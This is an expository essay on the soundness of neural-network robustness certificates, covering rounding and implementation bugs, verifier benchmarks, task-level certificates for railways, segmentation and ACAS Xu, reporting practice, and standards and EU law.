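In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a margin certifier and a computer-checked proof that the code does what it should. They also found two programming errors in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues.

One error was in the power iteration, which estimates a layer's norm. The code rescaled the vector to length 1 after each round, and to avoid dividing by zero it first added 10⁻⁹ to the length. When a layer's weights are small, the true length can be far below 10⁻⁹. The rescaled vector is then too short, which makes the estimated norm too small. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code reported a norm of about 0.0000094.

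Anyone who supplies a network can make this error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network was no more robust than before, but the old certifier now reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Attacks within that budget changed 8,682 of the 10,000 test predictions, all of them certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

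The other error was in the comparison of scores. The code took each rival class's score and added the most that class could gain on the winner within ε. It issued a certificate only if none of these sums exceeded the winning score. The code excluded the winner from this comparison by setting its entry to minus infinity, but it did the same to every class tied with the winner. When all the scores are equal, no rival remains, and the code certifies the prediction for any ε. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, where the correct radius is 0.

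An attacker with access to the model can use gradient descent to search for such an input, aiming for scores that are all zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on their networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

Rounding caused a third problem. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the old certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified every prediction at every budget.

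### What rounding does

The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits of a number, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. As a result, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

Rounding errors can make the certifier's own calculation wrong. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside computed radii by moving an input towards the decision boundary by almost the certified radius, then trying many neighbouring floating-point values. This succeeded against more than half of the certificates for random linear classifiers, for which the radius formula is exact, and against up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. The rates were lower, but still above zero, when the perturbation's true size, and not just its rounded size, had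 to be within the radius. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a reliable fix, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the calculation.

The evidence is weaker for randomized smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) could not reproduce an attack by Jin and colleagues on smoothing certificates. It suggests that the attack's apparent successes may have been due to chance in the sampling, since a narrow majority among noisy copies doesn't establish that the smoothed prediction has changed. It still proposes a version of smoothing that stays sound under rounding.

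Exact arithmetic in the certifier doesn't solve the problem of rounding in the network itself. Tobler and colleagues compute with exact fractions, but their proof treats the network as a function on real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for inputs where this makes the proven certifier wrong.

The search started from a test image, found a nearby image in another class, and narrowed the gap until it had one point on each side of the boundary. It then moved the first point away from the boundary as long as the certifier still issued a certificate whose region included the second. Murray collected 30 such pairs for each of three networks at each of three precisions and confirmed them with exact arithmetic.

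In 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The usual perturbation budgets for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. The search had also placed the certified points almost on the boundary; they were not test images. In 16-bit formats the radii were larger, and some could matter in practice.

Murray then built networks that fail at ordinary perturbation sizes. These networks add a constant of one to four million to every value in the last hidden layer, then subtract its effect from the scores. The two steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.06 to 0.25 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail the prediction depends on. Attacks using only ordinary 8-bit pixel values refuted certificates for 24 MNIST, 204 Fashion MNIST and 370 CIFAR-10 test images.

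### A condition that allows for rounding

Murray also gives a corrected margin test. Let m be the lead over a rival class that the running program computes at x, and let L now bound how fast that lead can change in the real-number network. The prediction holds throughout the ball if, for every rival,

m − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E_ball bounds it at every other point in the ball. The proof goes from one kind of arithmetic to the other and back:

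1. At any x′ in the ball, the computed lead is at least the real-number lead minus E_ball.
2. The real-number lead at x′ is at least the real-number lead at x minus Lε.
3. The real-number lead at x is at least m minus E_centre.

The indirect argument is necessary because the rounded program's output changes in tiny jumps, so the program isn't Lipschitz and step 2 doesn't apply to it directly. The certifier computes both error terms layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by roughly its operator norm, and it adds its own rounding error. The certifier also checks that no number is too large for the format.

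These are the certified accuracies for 32-bit networks with and without the correction. The last column uses a second run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the error instead of assuming its worst-case value.

| Data | ε | Clean | Real numbers assumed | Corrected | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
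| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy. The 62-class character network has the same hidden layers but loses less than a percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the difference. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, and a typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as the perturbation budget, compared with 35 times for the character images. The certificates were lost because the certifier refused to issue them, which doesn't show that rounding makes those predictions vulnerable.

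All certificates survive the correction for 64-bit networks, but none do for 16-bit networks. A 16-bit number keeps only 11 binary digits, so each operation can be wrong by one part in 2,048. Over the 3,072 inputs to the first CIFAR-10 layer, the guaranteed error bound grows to about 3.5 times the sum of the products' absolute values, which is too large to be useful. Actual errors are usually much smaller, and some chips multiply in 16 bits but add in 32, a combination Murray's proof doesn't cover yet.

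### How much this matters

32-bit rounding looks like a small problem for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at the usual perturbation budget and changed the prediction on 3,342 of them. The certifier that assumes real-number arithmetic had certified 46.1% of the images, and the published percentages imply that none of these were among the 3,342. The known failures on such networks require very carefully chosen inputs.

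A broad collapse is possible when someone has designed the weights to cause it, as with the rescaled MNIST network. The networks that Szász and colleagues used to mislead verifiers go further, because they fail on clean inputs. One contains a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and uses the result to detect the precision. Its accuracy is 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Another, which responds to the order of additions, scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. (The verifiers did detect that one, but they all missed the one that detects precision.)

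Rounding is therefore less of a risk for an organization that trains and certifies its own 32-bit network than for one that downloads a network and trusts the certificate that comes with it. With 16-bit arithmetic, even the first organization currently has no useful proof of this kind.

Machine-checked certifiers remove some of these risks, and their drawbacks are moderate. Tobler and colleagues estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Their certifier took 17 minutes to compute the Lipschitz bounds for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was at most 0.22 points below the old certifier's figures for the same networks, which suggests that power iteration had been fairly accurate on them.

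The larger drawback is that the proven certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its 36.0% on CIFAR-10 is less than half of what *LipNeXt* reports at nearly the same budget. Murray's version reduces the 19 hours to about 20 seconds by doing the heavy multiplication in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the error, but the computer-checked proof then covers only the mathematics, not the Python code. The proof also assumes standard rounding, which the TensorFlow library doesn't follow for extremely small 32-bit numbers.

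### Attacking inside the radius

Anyone can test a certificate by running an attack inside its radius. Jung and Szyller point out that a single success refutes the certificate, which rules out every such attack. One adversarial example would not refute an ordinary robustness claim, because a model with 60% accuracy under attack is already expected to fail on 40% of inputs.

To refute a certificate, an attack has to change the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It should run against the deployed program, with the same precision and software. The evaluator should then recompute the perturbation's size exactly, since a point that lies outside the ball by even a rounding error does not refute the certificate. Murray kept the attacks slightly inside the ball for this reason. With smoothing, both predictions need enough noisy copies to rule out chance, and at the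 usual setting about one certificate in a thousand may be wrong anyway.

A successful attack within the certified radius shows that something is broken, but not whether the fault is in L, the rounding, the code or a confusion of norms. A failed attack is much less informative. Jung and Szyller trained smoothed and interval-certified networks on some deliberately mislabelled images, then searched for perturbations that restored the original labels. They succeeded on 23% to 32% of the images that had kept the false label, but never within a certified radius. That is reassuring, but PGD also misses the examples that Jin and colleagues found, some of which are inside the radius by a margin that shows up only in the thirteenth decimal place.

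Testing a verifier on problems with known answers is more informative. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify particular points inside the perturbation ball while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept the wrong class's lead at those points small, because a large lead made the points easier for attacks to find, and discarded any point that a stronger attack still found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports one of these cases as robust must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in three leading tools: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

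Verifiers had previously been checked mainly against each other. At a 2023 competition, Marabou reported verifying 100% of one set of problems on which no participant had found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of how the tool used an external solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the new benchmark in which every case has a counterexample, so a report of successful verification probably indicates a bug.

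## Certifying and reporting what the task needs

Certified accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the people who run a system care more about operational hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a train running at full speed towards a fallen tree. Whether a classifier's mistake creates a hazard depends on which mistake it is, how often the situation arises, and what the rest of the system does next.

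### A certified accuracy of 90% without the obstacles

Suppose a driverless train uses a classifier to label each camera view of the track "clear" or "obstacle", and brakes when the label is "obstacle". The test set has 900 clear views and 100 with an obstacle, and the classifier labels them all correctly. At the chosen perturbation budget, a sound certifier proves robustness for all 900 "clear" predictions and for none of the "obstacle" predictions.

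Certified accuracy is 90%, but the certificates don't rule out an attack that hides every obstacle. Some obstacle predictions may be robust even though they aren't certified. A classifier that always answered "clear" would also have a certified accuracy of 90%.

Another classifier is certified correct on 755 clear views and 95 obstacles. Its certified accuracy is only 85%, but an attack within the budget can hide at most 5 of the 100 obstacles. An attacker might cause needless braking on up to 145 clear views, though most railways would probably accept that trade-off.

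Suppose the trains make 100,000 trips a year and meet an obstacle on one trip in 1,000. A simple radar brake, which uses no machine learning, stops the train for 99 of every 100 obstacles that the classifier misses. In the worst case, the 90% classifier misses all 100 obstacles a year, and the trains fail to brake for one of them. The 85% classifier misses about 5 a year, so the trains fail to brake about once every 20 years. Removing the radar would multiply both failure rates by 100 without changing any accuracy figure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers non-AI safety functions like this one for AI-controlled equipment.

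### Certificates for a task measure

A certificate can bound the measure that the task depends on. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* does this for Lipschitz-bounded networks that label every pixel of an image. Its certificates answer two questions: how bad the measure can get for a given budget, and how large a budget an attacker needs to push it past a given limit. For pixel accuracy, the calculation has three steps:

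1. Give each correctly labelled pixel the usual radius, its margin divided by √2L. Pixels that are already wrong get a radius of 0.
2. Treat the attacker's budget as shared. The Lipschitz bound limits how far the scores of all the pixels can move together, so an attack can change a group of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε².
3. Sort the pixels from the smallest radius upwards and add the squares until the next one would exceed ε². No attack within the budget can make more pixels wrong than this.

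For example, take five pixels with radii of 0, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.2, and a budget of 0.1. Four of the radii are below the budget, so separate certificates would guarantee only one correct pixel. But the squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0085, and adding the fourth makes 0.0166, which exceeds the squared budget of 0.01, so at least two pixels stay correct. To make a fourth pixel wrong, an attacker needs a budget of at least √0.0166, or about 0.129.

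On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 77.34% at 0.17. Each image took about 0.1 seconds. Randomized smoothing of an unconstrained network did slightly better, with 83.13% and 84.84%, but needed 80 and 120 noisy copies and about a minute per image. With only 60 copies, its results fell to 53.48% and 38.91%. (The smoothing figures come from 100 images, and the others from the whole test set.)

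Pixel accuracy has the same weakness as certified accuracy. If pedestrians cover 1% of a street scene, a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% leaves room for an attack that erases all of them. The remedy is to run the same calculation on only the pixels that truly belong to the important class, which gives an upper limit on the share that the network can miss. The researchers did this for polyps in endoscopy images:

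| Budget (ℓ2) | Largest possible share of polyp pixels missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.2% |
| 0.2 | 76.8% |
| 0.3 | 87.1% |

These guarantees are weak. Even at a budget of 0.1, which is smaller than the usual 36/255, the certificate guarantees only that the network finds 38.8% of the polyp pixels.

The answers to the second question look better, since pushing the missed share above 70% takes an average budget of at least 0.423, but this minimum budget varies widely between images. If the figures in the table are averages over images, at least 57% of the images must have a limit above 70% at a budget of 0.3, so for most images the certificate doesn't rule out a 70% miss rate at a budget well below 0.423.

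A limit on missed pixels can also be meaningless, because a network that labels every pixel as polyp misses none. Class overlap, or intersection over union, counts both missed pixels and false ones. It is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class in truth, in the prediction, or in both. If a polyp covers 100 pixels and the network labels exactly those pixels, losing 10 lowers the overlap to 90%, and adding 10 false ones lowers it to 100/110, or about 91%. A certificate for overlap has to account for the most damaging mix of missed and false pixels an attacker can cause, and the researchers provide such a certificate.

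Measuring accuracy, missed pixels and overlap requires the true labels. The researchers also certify a measure for use in operation, the share of pixels whose predictions stay the same, which an operator can calculate without labels for any part of an image. Those stable predictions may still be wrong, as with a single classifier.

### From one output to a control loop

In many systems, each output changes the next input. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early version stored its advice in a 2-gigabyte table, which researchers compressed into 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each to save memory. Every second, the system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network then uses the distance between the aircraft, their angles and their speeds to score five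 options: a weak or strong turn left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means doing nothing.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with an exact solver. Two of the properties require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead, and the solver proved both on all 42 networks it tested. Six properties, including these two, held on every network tested. A seventh held on 41 networks and timed out on 4, and an eighth timed out on the only network it concerned. The solver found counterexamples to the remaining two, although one counterexample turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

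Each property concerns a single output, as a robustness certificate does. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice actually prevents collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up that question. They defined the hazard as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left, and searched backwards from it:

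1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks have only a finite number of inputs.
2. Divide the unsafe states into small sets, about 1.27 million of them.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and run the networks to see which of those states would have produced the advice that led there.
4. Repeat this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active. A path that reaches this distance is a complete encounter ending in the hazard.
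5. Replay the encounter without rounding.

The search found unsafe encounters in the original system, usually in less than a minute, even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. A proof that the network orders a turn would be correct here but wouldn't prevent the collision. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

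These results concern an early prototype, and such encounters are rare. Simulations of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude produced about 17 of them on average. When vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or one in every 14 batches of 1.5 million, so random testing could easily have missed them.

Bak and Tran also proved that if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs never reaches the hazard under the same assumptions. The proof took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks without rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. The original system had an unsafe encounter at 964 feet per second.

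In a control loop, later outputs can also correct a wrong one before it does harm. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that wrong advice can steer an aircraft towards the intruder, but the aircraft may still pass safely if the system corrects itself a second later. A count of wrong outputs can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

Single-output proofs remain a common test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the original ten properties, which give 186 problems. Some originally took days to solve, and every problem now has a time limit of 116 seconds.

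### Guarantees that hold on average

The computation needed for certification also limits what operators can use. Smoothing an ImageNet classifier can take 2,000 runs of the network per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a faster test, such as approving a prediction when the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They tune the threshold on clean, unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future ones. This gives up the guarantee for each input. They guarantee only that the rate at which the test approves predictions changed by an attack, averaged over future inputs, is at most 5% (or another chosen rate).

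An attacker can also raise the classifier's confidence, so the tuning has to allow for that. In one version, the researchers apply the quick test to noisy copies of clean inputs and require an average false-approval rate low enough that no perturbation within the radius can raise it above 5%. For a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit on clean inputs is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%.

| Method | Images certified | Runs to certify | Runs including the prediction |
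|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it refuses | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The measured error rate was 2.29%, comfortably within the limit. The percentages in the table include certified predictions that are wrong.

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so it is less strict than it sounds. If the test approves 56.11% of inputs, an attack could have changed up to 8.9% of the approved predictions. The guarantee also sets no limit for any particular class. In the railway test set, 5% of all inputs is 50 images, or half of the obstacles. In real operation, obstacles would be much rarer than one view in 20, so the guarantee would hold even if attacks hid all of them and the test approved every false "clear".

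The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs resemble those used for tuning. An attacker who controls which scenes the camera records, for example by putting obstacles on the track, can break that assumption without altering the images themselves. Even without such an attacker, an unlucky set of tuning inputs can push the false-approval rate above 5%, because the guarantee also averages over possible tuning sets.

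### What a report has to state

Suppose a supplier offers the railway a third classifier with this report: "The model is certified robust at ε = 0.1. All 1,000 test images passed. Accuracy is 96%, and 91% under a PGD attack." The left column below lists what a reader needs to detect a vacuous pass, and the right column gives the supplier's answers when the railway asks for each item.

| Needed | First report | Supplier's answer |
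|---|---|---|
| Property proved | "certified robust" | scores move by at most Lε |
| Norm and units | 0.1 | ℓ2, after dividing pixel values by 0.25 |
| Clean accuracy | 96% | 91.2% of all images |
| Certified accuracy at the same budget | missing | 70.0%, from a margin certificate |
| Attacked accuracy at the same budget | 91% | 83.5%, from a stronger attack |
| Attack strength | "PGD" | originally 5 steps from one start, now 100 steps from 20 starts |
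| Results by class | missing | given below |
| Abstentions | missing | left out of the original accuracies |

Every network passes that check, as the EEG decoder did, so the 1,000 passes are worthless as evidence. The budget is also smaller than it looks, because in the original pixel values it is 0.025, enough to change one colour value of one pixel by about 6 brightness steps.

The clean accuracy fell from 96% to 91.2% because the supplier had left out the 50 images on which the classifier abstained, counting 912 right answers out of 950 instead of 1,000. Accuracy under attack fell further with the new attack, and the railway should ask whether more attack steps would lower it again. The three corrected accuracies are in the order that a sound certifier requires, so they give no sign of a broken certificate.

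The results by class matter most for the decision:

| | Clear views (900) | Obstacles (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without attack | 870 | 42 |
| Abstained without attack | 10 | 40 |
| Right under attack | 820 | 15 |
| Abstained under attack | 25 | 30 |
| Right and certified | 700 | 0 |

None of the certificates covers an obstacle. If the train brakes whenever the classifier abstains, the dangerous cases are the obstacles that the classifier calls clear, which rise from 18 to 55 under attack. If the train carries on, abstentions are dangerous too, and the total rises from 58 to 85. A report therefore has to state how many abstentions there were in each class and what the system does after one. When nobody knows what the system does, counting abstentions as errors is a sensible default. The segmentation researchers counted them this way when they compared their method with smoothing.

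Results by class are still averages. Jung and Szyller also ran their mislabelled-image test on a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, using the 1% of training images that looked easiest to attack. Ordinary attacks at 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while perturbations within the same budget restored the true label on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned. Restoring a true label is probably easier than imposing a false one, so the 91.10% figure does not estimate how often attacks succeed on ordinary inputs. The result is still a good reason to report the size of the smallest successful perturbations alongside any average.

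### What standards and the law ask for

The main international standard on this subject is ISO/IEC 24029. Its Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal proofs and defines two properties that the supplier had confused in its report. Stability is how much an output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much it varies. The bound Lε limits sensitivity. For classification, ISO/IEC recommends a stability criterion, which has to hold across a whole stated domain, not just for a set of examples.

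Anyone who uses such a criterion must specify the input domain, the output space and the expected property, and must already know what the output should be. A supplier who followed this clause would have stated the property and the perturbation set from the start. The clause doesn't require suppliers to report accuracy under attack or results by class.

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) covers statistical tests. Voting on it has closed, according to its ISO/IEC page, but it isn't a standard yet. The draft requires evaluators to set and justify their thresholds before the assessment, which stops them from choosing a budget that the system happens to pass. In one of its methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. A constant classifier would pass this test, so the test also needs a minimum accuracy.

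The draft's clause on adversarial robustness calls for the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation and suggests PGD, among other methods. It doesn't specify the number of steps or starting points, so the supplier's five-step attack would satisfy it. The draft is more careful about control loops, warning that a sample of sequences can miss the ones that lead to a dangerous state. Random simulations of ACAS Xu, for example, could easily miss them.

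Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph (reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX) also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs or performance. The article doesn't set a perturbation norm, a perturbation budget or a minimum certified accuracy. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions of performance. On that reading, a proof that a model's scores change slowly as its input changes wouldn't be enough.

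The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices.

European standards will have to supply the detail. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* explains that the European Commission has requested standards on both subjects, and that companies with Annex III systems can use them to be presumed compliant with the law. Each subject will have its own document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's project page for the robustness part, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work, and DIN gives the same date for the accuracy part. A cybersecurity standard is further along. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's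 *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went to members for comment in May.

If separate standards cover accuracy and robustness, a supplier might show good accuracy on clean inputs under one and stable outputs under the other, without anyone measuring accuracy under attack. Whether this can happen will depend on the final texts.

### The dispute over false security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They compare certificates with differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published data reveal about individuals. Companies that use differential privacy have reasons to be vague about how much protection they give, so a privacy guarantee can end up serving as advertising. Cullen and colleagues also note that in a small organization, simply recording certificates may be enough to satisfy an auditor.

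Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. They accept the first, that a partial guarantee still improves security, though they worry about neglected defences. The second is that certificates are a tool for specialists, who know their limits. They answer that managers and customers who don't know those limits will also rely on certificates.

The reply about partial guarantees is mathematically correct, since the 700 certificates for clear views guarantee that an attacker within the budget cannot cause needless braking in those views. Whether certificates make people careless is an empirical question, and Cullen and colleagues offer no data on it. They call for studies of how users' expectations depend on the way certificates are presented, similar to the studies done on differential privacy.

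In the railway example, the 700 certificates do no harm if the operator knows that none of them covers an obstacle, because the operator will then keep the radar brake. But an operator who has read only "certified robust" might remove the radar to save money, and the train would then not brake for any obstacle that the classifier missed.
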